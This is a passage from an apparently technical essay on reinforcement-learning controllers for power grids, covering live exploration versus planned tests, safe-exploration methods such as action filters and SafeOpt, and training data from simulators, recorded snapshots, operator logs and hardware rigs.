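The best-known commercial examples control cooling. According to Su and colleagues, DeepMind's controller for Google's data centres read thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the best one. The local control system checked that action before carrying it out. In live experiments, a later version saved about 9 per cent of the energy at one commercial site and about 13 per cent at another. These results show that the method works on real equipment, but not how much of the saving came from learning on site.

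A bad action in an office causes only discomfort, and the temperature changes slowly. If a house loses heat at 5 kW and needs 10 kWh to warm by 1°C, switching the heating off for five minutes cools it by about 0.04°C. An ordinary thermostat has plenty of time to take over. At Landesbergen in 2006, by contrast, the line tripped two seconds after the coupler closed. Servers can overheat within minutes without cooling, so the check by the local system and a working fallback matter more in data centres than in houses.

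A building also usually has one owner, who bears the losses from the controller's mistakes and keeps the savings. That owner can decide whether a trial is worth the risk without most of the harm falling on other people. A transmission operator's trial puts others at risk, because a cascading failure can spread to neighbouring operators and their customers.

A microgrid, a small grid that can run separately from the main one, has some of the same advantages. A university might own all of it and use the main grid as a fallback. But once the microgrid disconnects, it has few spinning machines to steady the frequency, and a mistake can black it out within seconds. Su and colleagues recommend early pilot projects in microgrids, in buildings, and in programmes that shift customers' demand.

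### How exploration compares with a planned test

Most of the planned tests share five conditions. A learning controller that can change the grid's topology without restriction meets almost none of these conditions, but one that adjusts the voltage on a single feeder can meet them.

| Condition | Topology learner with its full list of actions | Voltage learner with fixed limits on one feeder |
|---|---|---|
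| Engineers predict the effects beforehand | Only if they simulate each action in the current state of the grid | Yes, because they know the size of each voltage step |
| The disturbance is small | No, one action can shift hundreds of megawatts | Yes, about 0.6 per cent of the voltage per step |
| Staff choose the time | No, random actions can come at any decision | Yes, staff can restrict trials to suitable hours |
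| Somebody can stop it in time | Not if a line trips within seconds | Yes, and a fixed limit also works without staff |
| Affected parties know or agree | No, nobody can announce an action before the program picks it | Mostly, since the voltage stays within the standard range |

Some of these tests do not meet every condition. The Baltic test was not small, but the operators had prepared for months and had nearly every power plant running. The Swiss controller runs day and night, with an automatic fallback instead of staff watching every step. A test can be acceptable despite falling short on one condition if it meets the others well enough, but in each case the operators knew roughly how bad the result could be and had prepared for it.

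Engineers can know the limit of an action's effect without knowing the effect itself. Bonneville's engineers probe the grid because they don't know exactly how it will respond, but they do know that 20 MW on a well-damped grid can do very little harm. This answers the earlier worry that a trial is either predictable and useless or unpredictable and dangerous, because some trials have uncertain results within a range that is entirely safe.

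Operators can rarely test a small version of a topology action, because a circuit breaker is either open or closed. Engineers can still simulate the action and the loss of each of the other lines, but then they depend on the model being accurate for a large disturbance.

Live tests are also much less frequent than a learner's exploratory actions. Bonneville planned two test days for 2025. A topology learner with a 5 per cent exploration rate takes about 14 random actions a day, far too many for staff to notify every neighbour and obtain approval each time. Software could do some of this checking before each action, as safe exploration methods attempt to do, but it would have to replace the judgement of the dispatcher who sees that the control room is too busy for a test.

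### Where the prohibition is weakest

The case for a ban is weakest for a controller that changes the voltage on one feeder in small steps, within limits it cannot override. NB Power has already changed the voltage for thousands of customers by about eight times the size of one regulator step to learn something useful. It would be hard to justify barring a program from making a smaller change for the same reason.

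Such a controller could learn how much energy each voltage level saves on that feeder, and how that saving varies with the season and time of day. Suppose that daily energy use, after adjustment for the weather, still varies with a standard deviation of 3 per cent. With NB Power's ratio, a 5 per cent voltage reduction saves 3.5 per cent of the energy, and the controller could detect this saving at two standard errors after about six days at each voltage. A single regulator step saves only 0.44 per cent, and detecting that would take about 375 days at each of the two settings, or 750 days in total. A hundred similar feeders could together collect that much data in about eight days.

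The controller could also measure the feeder's sensitivities and find equipment that does not follow its commands, like the Swiss inverters. Utilities often lack good models of their distribution grids, so they can learn more from live data here than on a transmission grid. The utility would have to limit how often the controller moves the regulator, because the mechanical contacts wear out.

Much of this doesn't need reinforcement learning. NB Power measured its savings with a fixed schedule and ordinary regression. Reinforcement learning has a modest advantage with electric heating, where the effect of a lower voltage is partly delayed. On a winter morning, a controller that scored each five-minute step separately would overestimate the saving because it would miss the energy the heaters use later. A controller that added up the whole day would count that energy.

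## Whether safe exploration methods remove the objection

So far the learner has mostly been free to pick any action on its list. Research on safe exploration aims to build learners that stay within constraints while they learn. A learner that could do this on a live grid would answer the main physical objection to online exploration. It could also correct errors left over from training in a simulator.

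The methods differ in what engineers must know before learning starts. Penalizing violations requires only a way to measure them, so the learner finds the limits by breaking them. To prevent violations from the first action onward, engineers need either a model of the grid, or a safe starting point together with a reliable bound on how sharply conditions can worsen as the learner moves away from it.

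### Penalties and constrained objectives

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the learner breaks a limit. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) notes that a small penalty does not eliminate voltage violations, while a very large one makes the learner too cautious to explore.

A constrained objective adjusts the penalty automatically. Each violation has a cost $c$, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest reward that also satisfies

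$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The guarantee is that, if training converges as intended, the final policy's expected violation cost is at most $d$. It doesn't cover the training period, and even afterwards it limits only an average. Suppose, ignoring the discount factor, that each five-minute step with an overload has a violation cost of 1 and that $d$ is 1 per month. A policy that overloads a line for 20 steps in a row in one month out of twenty, and never otherwise, satisfies the constraint. But the grid can easily lose a line that is overloaded for 100 minutes.

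Yu and colleagues call this a fatal flaw. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes constraints on such averages from constraints that must hold at every step. According to Su and colleagues, most power system constraints are of the second kind.

During training, the usual algorithm multiplies the penalty for violating a constraint by a weight $\lambda$ and raises the weight when the learner violates it. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues use a simple version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020), which doubles $\lambda$ after any training round with a violation and halves it after a clean one. If an unsafe action stays attractive until $\lambda$ reaches 100, and $\lambda$ starts at 1, it takes seven rounds with violations to pass that threshold. After the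 next clean round, $\lambda$ drops from 128 to 64, and the action may become attractive again.

They tested the method on a simulated grid with 39 buses (connection points), where the learner disconnected customers to restore voltage after a short circuit. In one test, after ordinary training, three of the four monitored voltages were still below 90 per cent of nominal half a second after the fault cleared. The constrained version met the recovery standard for all four. The method can therefore improve the final policy, but it needs violations during training to set the weight, and they do not report how many occurred.

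A barrier function is supposed to prevent violations during training too. In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) subtract a term proportional to $1/(V-0.7)^2$ from the reward. Here $V$ is the voltage as a fraction of nominal, and 0.7 is the limit just after a fault. The term grows without bound as the voltage approaches the limit, and they conclude that the learner will "almost surely" never cross it.

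This argument is incomplete because a simulated voltage moves in steps. It can drop from 0.75 to 0.65 without taking any value in between, and the barrier term is 400 at both values. Su and colleagues class both barrier functions and penalties as methods that encourage safety without guaranteeing it.

### Filters that check each action first

An action filter calculates the result of each proposed action and blocks any that would break a limit. It guarantees that, according to the model, no action the controller carries out breaks a modelled limit at the next step. This requires an accurate model, a complete list of limits, and at least one safe action in every state the grid can reach.

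*Safe Exploration Reinforcement Learning for Load Restoration using Invalid Action Masking* (Vu, Vu and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that reconnects customers after an outage. A mask removes invalid actions from the learner's options before it chooses. On simulated networks of 13 and 123 nodes, the learner violated no physical constraints. A live trial would need the same result, but if the simulator and the mask use the same constraints, the simulated result shows only that the mask works as designed, and the constraints may not match those of a real network.

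Sometimes no safe action is available. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, forced line outages on the simulated 14-substation grid and blocked any action that would load a line above 98 per cent of its rating. With the filter, an ordinary policy lasted 158 of 200 steps on average, compared with 50 without it, but the most heavily loaded line still reached an average peak of 114 per cent. The only available actions were to disconnect one line or do nothing, and after an outage neither may be enough. A two-level policy with the same filter lasted all 200 steps, with an average peak of 85 per cent. Malik gives no count of violations during training. (The paper still contains drafting notes, so its figures deserve some caution.)

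A filter that checks only the next step would also fail to detect the danger in the earlier three-line corridor, unless it simulated the loss of each remaining line. On a grid with 200 lines, this simulation takes about 200 more calculations per proposal. Even at one second each, a computer could check one proposal within a five-minute step. More complex filters plan several steps ahead and require the plan to end in a state known to be safe.

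A filter without a grid model could copy a human supervisor. Yu and colleagues describe a program that learns from the times a person blocked an action. In complex environments, the person would have to supervise for more than a year before the program could take over.

Filtering can also keep the learner from finding out that its proposed action was unsafe, if it receives the ordinary reward after the filter replaces that action. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2025) therefore reduces the correction gradually during training, until the network produces safe actions by itself. On a live grid, engineers would have little reason to remove the filter, and they could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each blocked proposal.

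### Stability guarantees

For voltage control, engineers can restrict the learner to policies that they have proved stable. Suppose one inverter controls one voltage. If the voltage is $e$ volts above its target, the controller reduces reactive power by $k e$, and each unit of reactive power changes the voltage by $x$ volts. The next error is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - xk)\,e_t,$$

which shrinks as long as $k$ lies between 0 and $2/x$. The learner may choose any $k$ in that range. With many inverters, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of sensitivities takes the place of $x$.

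The guarantee is that the modelled voltages return to their targets after a disturbance, whichever permitted policy the learner chooses, but it depends on the sensitivities being right. If engineers believe that $x$ is 0.5, they allow any $k$ below 4, and at $k=3$ the error should halve at every step. If $x$ is really 0.8, the error at $k=3$ grows by 40 per cent per step instead. Even when the system is stable, the voltage can overshoot its target and go outside its limits.

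*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) extended this approach to neural networks by limiting how steeply each controller's output can change with voltage. In its case studies, learning without these limits could produce unstable controllers. The safe version had an average cost about 18 per cent lower than the best linear controller. Nothing comparable exists for switching lines. Su and colleagues note that this kind of proof requires a suitable mathematical function for the system to be known in advance, and works poorly with several complex constraints at once.

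### Expanding outward from a known safe set

SafeOpt, the best-known Gaussian-process method, needs no model of the grid. It starts from a few settings that engineers know are safe and fits a statistical model to the results, which gives each setting $x$ an estimated result $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$. In a common version, it tries only settings for which

$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h,$$

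where $h$ is the safety threshold and $\beta$ sets the margin. Each trial reduces the uncertainty nearby and can add new settings to the safe set.

SafeOpt guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 99 per cent, that it never tries a setting whose true result is below the threshold. To calculate a valid $\beta$, engineers need an upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how large the function is and how sharply it varies. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that this bound is hard to set in practice, so the algorithm has no formal guarantee if engineers simply pick a value.

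In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a wrong margin by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with one adjustable setting.

| How they set the margin | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| A fixed $\beta$ of 2, a common shortcut | 2,862 |
| The formula, with too low a norm | 1,338 |
| The formula, with the true norm | 0 |

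A 99 per cent guarantee would allow about 100 unsafe runs in 10,000. The theory works when the bound it assumes is correct, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive that bound from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases. Choosing a very high bound does not solve the problem, because the algorithm may then find no new setting safe enough to try.

Weber, Heid and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Data-Driven Power Electronics Control Design in Microgrids*, used SafeOpt on a single inverter on a laboratory bench, after first simulating the process. In the simulation, performance was nearly constant over a range of settings and then dropped steeply. SafeOpt tried settings beyond the drop because nothing in its data indicated that there was one. The researchers write that this would presumably have caused an emergency shutdown on a real system.

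SafeOpt was first tuned in extensive simulation, then improved the current controller's performance score by about 12 per cent on the test bench. The paper gives no count of violations on the bench. It concludes that only the simulations made a safe transfer possible, so even the method that needs no grid model depended on a model in practice.

| Example | What engineers must know beforehand | Violations during training | Test system |
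|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained objective, Vu and colleagues | How to measure a violation | Expected by design, no count given | Simulated 39-bus grid |
| Action mask, Vu and colleagues | Which actions are invalid in each state | Zero | Simulated 13- and 123-node networks |
| Stability limits, *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* | How voltage responds to reactive power | The guarantee covers stability, not limit violations | Simulated network |
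| SafeOpt, Weber and colleagues | Safe starting settings and a bound on the function | No count given for the bench | One inverter in a laboratory |

None of these tests used a public grid. Even *SAVER* (2021), a voltage controller meant to be safe during training as well as in use, trained on power-flow equations.

### A dilemma about the model

To certify an action as safe when nobody has taken it in the grid's present state, engineers need to predict its result. If their model is accurate enough for that, the controller can try the action in simulation and learn most of what it would learn from a live trial, at no risk. With a less accurate model, the controller would learn more from the live trial, but the safety certificate would be unreliable.

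The argument applies most directly to action filters. A filter that simulates an action already predicts the resulting line flows, so the learner can use those predictions without anyone operating a breaker. But both halves of the dilemma have exceptions.

### What live data add when the model is safe but imprecise

Certifying that an action is safe is easier than predicting all its effects. A model that estimates a line's loading at 60 per cent of its rating, give or take 10 percentage points, is accurate enough to rule out an overload but may be too imprecise to show which of two safe actions is cheaper.

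Energy losses, for example, grow with the square of the current, so a 10 per cent error in the current becomes an error of about 21 per cent in the losses. If a model predicts losses of 5.0 MW with one arrangement of a substation and 5.2 MW with another, it cannot reliably rank them, although both are clearly safe. If the difference is real, the better arrangement saves about 1,750 MWh a year, worth roughly €88,000 at €50 per MWh. Operators could measure the losses just before and after switching between them.

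Live trials can also show how customers' demand responds to voltage, as NB Power's trial did, and reveal delays that are missing from a model, such as the slow response of the Swiss inverters.

Weber and colleagues also found that their bench equipment behaved differently from the simulation. The best-performing current controller had a proportional gain (how strongly it reacts to an error) of 0.042 volts per ampere on the bench and 0.024 in simulation. Some of this difference may come from how thoroughly each search covered the settings, but the performance score also improved less on the bench than in simulation.

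The first half of the dilemma is therefore too strong, because engineers can learn useful things from live trials that they cannot learn from a safe but imprecise model. But most of these are single numbers, such as a delay or the energy saved per volt. Engineers can measure them in a few planned trials and put them into the simulator, where the learner can take its millions of steps. So they have a reason to run live experiments, but much less reason to let a policy learn from scratch on the grid.

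### Whether conservative bounds rescue the certificate

Engineers who distrust their model can add a safety margin. Fiedler and colleagues propose a version of SafeOpt that replaces the norm with two quantities engineers are more likely to know, a maximum slope $L$ and a maximum measurement error $E$. After measuring a result $y$, the algorithm treats a setting at distance $D$ as safe if

$$y - E - L D \ge h.$$

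If $L$ and $E$ are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty, however badly the statistical model fits.

Safe exploration could work well on a distribution feeder, where conservative bounds can still leave the learner room to explore. Suppose the lowest customer voltage is 118 volts, the meter is accurate to within 0.5 volts and the limit is 114 volts. If a one-volt change at the regulator moves the customer's voltage by at most 1.2 volts, the learner can lower the regulator's output by up to 2.9 volts, which allows three steps of 0.75 volts. It can then measure again and decide whether a fourth step is safe. Engineers would need a further allowance for changes in demand between trials, but they wouldn't need an accurate model of the feeder.

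Other researchers estimate the missing norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety guarantees for a later version. Any such proof still needs an assumption about untried settings, and protection relays are a hard case because of their sharp thresholds.

Bounds on slope don't help with topology actions either, because a breaker has no intermediate positions to test first. Engineers can instead add a margin to the power-flow model's predictions. If the predictions for a line rated 400 MW are never wrong by more than 50 MW, a filter that blocks any action predicted to load the line above 350 MW prevents overloads on it. The filter also blocks some actions that would have kept the line within its rating, and on a heavily loaded grid those may be the useful ones. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning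 Meets the Power Grid*, lists uncertainty and scaling to large power systems among the remaining challenges for safe reinforcement learning.

### Limits missing from the model

A margin protects against errors in numbers that engineers know are uncertain, but it may not help when the engineers are wrong about a limit. In the 2006 disturbance, E.ON Netz's staff were working to a relay limit of 3,000 amperes, but the actual limit was 2,100.

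Closing the coupler added about 67 amperes and tripped the line, so the current must have reached between 2,100 and roughly 2,170 amperes. A filter with a perfect power-flow model but the wrong limit would have passed the action, even with a margin of 500 amperes. Blocking it would have required a margin of more than 800 amperes, over a quarter of the supposed limit. A filter that had the correct setting and checked the effect of losing each other line would have blocked both the coupling and the line opening half an hour earlier.

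Every controller faces this problem, including the human operators who run the grid today. But operators mostly repeat actions that have worked before. An exploring learner seeks out actions that the filter passes but nobody has tried, so it is likely to run into a missing limit sooner. If one in 10,000 exploratory actions hit a missing limit, a learner taking 5,256 of them a year would hit one about every two years, probably by tripping a line.

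An imperfect filter can still make exploration worthwhile. At the one-in-100,000 risk per action considered earlier, blocking 99 per cent of the dangerous actions would cut the expected cost of blackouts from $263 million a year to $2.6 million. A modest improvement in the policy could save enough to cover the remaining cost.

This is the best argument for filtered exploration on a transmission grid, and it depends on the 99 per cent figure. Simulator tests cannot establish that figure, because the dangerous actions the filter wrongly allows are the ones the model gets wrong. If the simulator and the filter share a wrong relay setting, the filter will have a perfect record in those tests. Engineers could compare the model's settings with those on the actual relays and look for past events that the model failed to predict. These checks would make the filter more trustworthy, but they would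 also improve the simulator and so leave less to learn on the grid.

### Live adaptation that survives the argument

The strongest candidate for safe exploration is still a voltage controller that makes small adjustments within fixed limits on a distribution feeder. It can update its policy from the results, including those no simulator predicted.

Taking measurements on a live grid to improve the simulator is also still acceptable, including on transmission grids. Operators can record how equipment responds in normal use, or add a small disturbance after calculating its largest possible effect. The policy stays fixed until engineers have corrected the simulator and retrained the policy in it.

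A narrow form of topology learning may also be acceptable. Operators could give a controller a short list of arrangements that they already use and let it learn which one has the lowest electrical losses. Before each change, a filter would check the grid in its present state and after the failure of any other single line. The controller would switch rarely and only when the grid was lightly loaded. A limit missing from the filter could still cause trouble, but much less often than if the controller were choosing among thousands of untried actions.

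Safe exploration methods do not yet justify letting a learner explore the full list of topology actions on a transmission grid. A safety filter would make this exploration much safer, but nobody can quantify the improvement, and the remaining danger comes from errors that neither the filter nor the simulator would reveal.

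## Where training data can come from instead

A controller that is not allowed to try every topology action on a live grid has to get most of its experience elsewhere. Researchers use simulators, recorded grid states, operators' logs and laboratory rigs. Each leaves out something important, and all four share some errors.

### Steady-state simulators

A steady-state simulator such as Grid2Op calculates the voltages and flows that a grid settles into after each change. If each calculation takes 10 milliseconds, a single processor can simulate ten million steps in 28 hours. Making that many decisions on a live grid, at one every five minutes, would take 95 years. The agent can also try any action in the simulator, however dangerous it would be on a real grid.

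The method assumes that the grid settles. It skips the seconds in which generators swing, voltages rise and relays may trip. Both the first trip at Landesbergen and the final collapse in Iberia would have fitted between two five-minute steps.

Marchesini and colleagues mention a debate about how often operators can safely switch a component without degrading it, so the limits on repeated switching in these simulators are also partly guesswork. They consider more realistic simulators a necessary step before deployment.

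### Dynamic simulators

A dynamic simulator computes how the grid responds to a disturbance by solving differential equations for the generators, their controls and customers' motors. It typically advances a few milliseconds per step. At 5 milliseconds per step, simulating five minutes of grid time takes 60,000 steps, compared with one in Grid2Op. Electromagnetic simulators, which trace the shape of each voltage wave, often use steps of 50 microseconds, so the same five minutes takes six million steps.

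Engineers therefore simulate short events. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, studied voltage instability that lasts 5 to 30 seconds. They report that existing methods needed tens of hours to days to train a good policy, even for small grids. Their method tests many slightly altered copies of the policy and moves the policy towards the copies that score best. Running the simulations in parallel cut training time on a 300-bus test grid by a factor of 136. If a simulator runs at the speed of a real grid, a million ten-second events take 116 days on one processor and less than three hours on a thousand processors.

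*Efficient Learning of Power Grid Voltage Control Strategies* (2024) identifies the conventional simulator as the main bottleneck and replaces it with a neural network. This speeds up training, but a network trained on a simulator reproduces the simulator's errors and introduces new ones.

Dynamic simulators can include protection, but only the relays that engineers have modelled, with the settings in the engineers' files.

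### HADREC, trained on a model of Texas

The HADREC project used this approach to develop emergency control for large grids. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, led it from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy.

After a short circuit, motors can stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low. Disconnecting some customers lets the voltage recover. In the 2020 version, the controller could disconnect up to 20 per cent of the demand at each controlled bus per step. Its reward fell when voltage was low and as it cut more demand. On the 300-bus grid, it lost 10,000 points if any voltage was still below 95 per cent of nominal four seconds after the short circuit cleared.

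In *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (2023), Huang, Huang and colleagues trained controllers on a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 buses and a peak demand of over 50,000 MW. They created 1,440 hourly patterns of demand and generation for two summer months and combined them with faults lasting about 0.05 to 0.4 seconds. They first trained a separate controller for each of three population centres, then trained the controllers further on the cases they had failed, and then trained them together.

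The designers trained the controllers on 14,000 scenarios and tested them on another 56,000. The controllers disconnected 26 per cent less demand on average than the usual load-shedding rules and scored better in 99.7 per cent of the tests. They did no better than the rules in the other 170 or so scenarios. The designers kept the rules as a backup, set to act after a longer delay.

All 70,000 scenarios used the same dynamic model of the grid, which Huang and colleagues describe as normal practice in the industry. The test scenarios included new combinations of demand and faults, but the grid's dynamics were the same as in training. Any error in the model, such as in how quickly motors stall, would therefore have been present in every test.

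The project later moved to real data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports that PacifiCorp supplied 30 planning cases and 1,008 control-room cases, and that the team tested its method on a real-world model with 20,000 buses. In tests with PacifiCorp's models and recorded data, response time improved by about 20 per cent over current industrial practice. The controller did not act on PacifiCorp's grid. The laboratory's *Industry Collaboration Powers New Generation of Grid Emergency Control Technology* (2021) describes the product as decision support for operators.

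### Recorded states replayed in a simulator

Control centres save a snapshot of the grid every few minutes, and researchers can start simulated trials from these snapshots. *Real-time scheduling of renewable power systems through planning-based reinforcement learning* (2023) did this for a Chinese provincial grid with 126 buses and 54 generators. Its simulator, GridSim, contains 105,120 snapshots, one for every five minutes of a year. The researchers used separate data from two consecutive years for training and testing.

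Replaying recorded snapshots gives the agent realistic combinations of weather, demand and generation, which are hard to invent. But a snapshot records only what happened after the action that operators took. When the agent chooses a different action, a power-flow program has to calculate the result, and the agent learns from any errors in that calculation.

The snapshots also include the effects of the operators' fixes. If a line overloaded at 14:00 and operators redispatched power stations, the 14:05 snapshot shows that line within its limit. An agent that starts from that snapshot practises on a problem the operators have already solved. To recover the original problem, researchers would have to remove the redispatch from the record and recalculate the flows.

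A snapshot is an estimate based on measurements. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, explain that a program called a state estimator works out demand and generation at every location and fills in for failed meters. It fits a model of the network to the available measurements. If the model has the wrong impedance for a line, the snapshot may be slightly wrong too, and a simulator that uses the same model won't reveal the error.

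### What "online" meant in Grid Mind

Grid Mind is a control project by GEIRI North America, a research institute in California, with companies of the State Grid Corporation of China. Duan's paper *Grid Mind* describes an agent that learns by interacting with simulations, a real grid or both. The project would be an exception to the prohibition if the agent had explored on a real grid.

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how the first version learned in simulation to keep voltages within limits on a 14-bus test grid. According to the *Grid Mind* slides (Shi and Wang, 2019), the agent began by choosing every action at random, and the probability of a random choice fell by 5 per cent after each episode, reaching 1 per cent after about 90 episodes. The slides also describe a plan for online training, in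 which a supervisor would verify each suggested action before anyone carried it out on the grid.

The 14-bus task was easier than it looked. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), the agent learned two sets of voltage set-points that worked for every scenario. Even at the highest demand in the tests, the lowest voltage was about 1 per cent above nominal, so the agent never had to deal with low voltage.

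*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that the team installed in November 2019 in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, a State Grid subsidiary. The prototype worked on the city grid of Zhangjiagang, which has 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators in five power stations. Every five minutes it received a snapshot from the control centre and proposed voltage set-points for the generators to reduce energy losses without breaking voltage or line limits.

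All the trial and error took place in the control centre's power-flow program. Each snapshot was a complete training episode in which the agent proposed set-points, the program calculated the result, and the agent tried again, for at most 10 to 40 rounds. In "online" training, one copy of the agent started from the best offline version and kept learning as new snapshots arrived. The team updated the models twice a week.

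From 3 December 2019 to 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The agent did badly on the first 150 or so, about half a day of data, and satisfactorily after that. It found valid settings for 99.41 per cent of the snapshots, with losses 3.6 per cent lower on average. It fully resolved the voltage violations in 1,014 of the 1,019 snapshots that had them. These results come from calculations. Diao and colleagues mention a separate pilot, then still under way, in which an agent would switch capacitors and reactors directly in a small zone.

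The data split makes the results less convincing. The researchers added two more copies of the snapshots, shuffled everything, and used 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. If they shuffled all three copies together, the agent would already have practised on about 96 per cent of its test cases, because the chance that both other copies of a test snapshot also landed in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. GridSim avoids this problem by using separate years for training and testing.

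Each episode also covered only one snapshot. The next snapshot showed the grid as the operators had run it, regardless of what the agent had proposed five minutes earlier, so the agent could not learn how its choices at noon would affect the evening peak.

Related projects use similar vocabulary. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate "offline training" from "online using" for a grid in Zhejiang province. In the online part, the trained agent adjusted generators in a planning model file. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) validated its method with "real operational data" from the East China Grid, which consisted of 120,000 recorded snapshots.

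### Operators' logs and the missing action

A log of operators' commands contains real actions and their real results, which a simulator can't provide. But operators are cautious and repeat what has worked before, so most possible actions never appear in the log.

Suppose a line ran close to its limit on 1,000 afternoons. Operators did nothing on most of them and redispatched power on the rest. They never split the substation at the end of the line. The table gives the average cost of each action in two hypothetical scenarios.

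| Action | Times in the log | Average cost, world A | Average cost, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 900 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Redispatch | 100 | €8,000 | €8,000 |
| Split the substation | 0 | €500 | €2 million |

Splitting the substation is by far the best action in world A but starts a cascade in world B. The log is identical in both worlds because it contains no example of the split. A learning method that uses only the log must therefore reach the same conclusion in both and be wrong in one, even if the log included another 10,000 afternoons of the same behaviour.

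A standard formula for judging a new policy from old records shows the same problem:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, $\mu$ is the operators' probability of taking it, and $r_i$ is the recorded reward, here the cost with a minus sign. Records count for more if the new policy favours the action more than the operators did. For a policy that always splits the substation, $\pi$ is zero for all 1,000 records, so the estimate is exactly zero. Since every real afternoon cost money, the untested policy looks better than anything the operators did.

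If operators had split the substation on only one of 1,000 afternoons, the record of that afternoon would get a weight of 1,000, and the estimate would depend entirely on it.

Q-learning on a log can also overestimate the value of actions that the log does not contain. Its update rule uses the highest estimated value among all actions in the next state, including those for which the neural network has no data, so it favours estimates that are too high. The learner cannot correct these errors without exploration, so methods for learning from logs usually penalise actions that the records do not support. This makes them safer, but it also keeps them from finding a better action that operators have overlooked.

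A controller could learn by imitating operators. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026), a survey of a field with similar control problems, notes that policies which copy expert actions lack robustness in unseen situations. On a grid, those are often the situations that matter most. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, some emergency tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career.

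Logs can mislead even about actions they do contain. Operators probably chose redispatch on the worst afternoons, which may be why it looks expensive in the table. A learner can allow for this if the log includes the line's loading, but not for reasons that nobody recorded. For example, a list of switching commands and line flows would not include RWE's telephone call to E.ON Netz in 2006.

Engineers can use a simulator to fill in the missing row of the table. The value then comes entirely from the simulator, not the log, so it is subject to all the simulator's errors.

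### Hardware rigs and training simulators

A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects a real device to a simulated grid. The simulator might calculate the current on a line while an amplifier feeds a scaled copy of it to an actual relay. If the relay trips, its signal goes back to the simulator, which disconnects the simulated line. Engineers can see the device's true delays and any behaviour missing from its manual without risking a blackout.

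A hardware rig can't run faster than real time, because the relays in it can't be sped up. At 30 seconds per trial, a rig completes 2,880 trials a day, and a million would take 347 days. A rig also holds only a handful of devices, whereas a large transmission grid has thousands of relays. Rigs are therefore more useful for correcting a simulator than for training a policy from scratch. For example, when Weber and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a laboratory inverter, the inverter needed a noticeably different controller setting from the simulated inverter.

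An operator training simulator reproduces a control room, with a model in place of the grid. It could supply experienced operators' responses to rare emergencies, which logs lack, and a session might cover several emergencies in a day. But a model still computes the results of the operators' actions, and operators may take more risks when they know that no customer will lose power.

### The sim-to-real gap

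The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the real system. For a power grid, it can come from ordinary mismatches between the simulator and the grid.

When a policy moves a line from one busbar to another, a steady-state simulator makes the change instantly and doesn't calculate the states in between. Real breakers take time to operate. If the new connection closes before the old one opens, the line briefly joins the two busbars, and power can flow between them. If the old connection opens first, the line is briefly out of service.

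A simulator with the wrong relay settings can teach a policy unsafe limits. If the simulated limit for the line at Landesbergen had been 3,000 amperes, a policy would have learned that 2,500 was safe, but the real line would have tripped at 2,100.

A substation meter that reads 100 MW may be measuring 100 MW of demand, or 150 MW of demand minus 50 MW from unobserved rooftop solar panels. The difference shows only when a disturbance disconnects the panels and the load on the substation jumps by half.

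*Inaccurate load models.* Simulators often describe how demand responds to voltage with

$$P = P_0\left(\frac{V}{V_0}\right)^{n},$$

where $P_0$ is the demand at the normal voltage $V_0$. For a plain electric heater $n$ is 2, and for electronic equipment that draws constant power it is 0. If the voltage falls by 10 per cent, the heater's current also falls by 10 per cent, but the electronic equipment draws 11 per cent more. A policy trained with the wrong $n$ could lower the voltage to relieve a line and overload it instead.

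The clearest recent measurement of the gap between simulation and real equipment comes from video games. When Zhou and colleagues moved an agent from simulation to their test bed, its performance fell by an amount equal to 1,160 per cent of human performance. Another agent, trained directly on the real equipment, reached about 49 per cent of human performance after 10 million steps. The rules of the games were the same in both settings, so delays and noise in observations and actions can be enough to ruin a policy trained in simulation.

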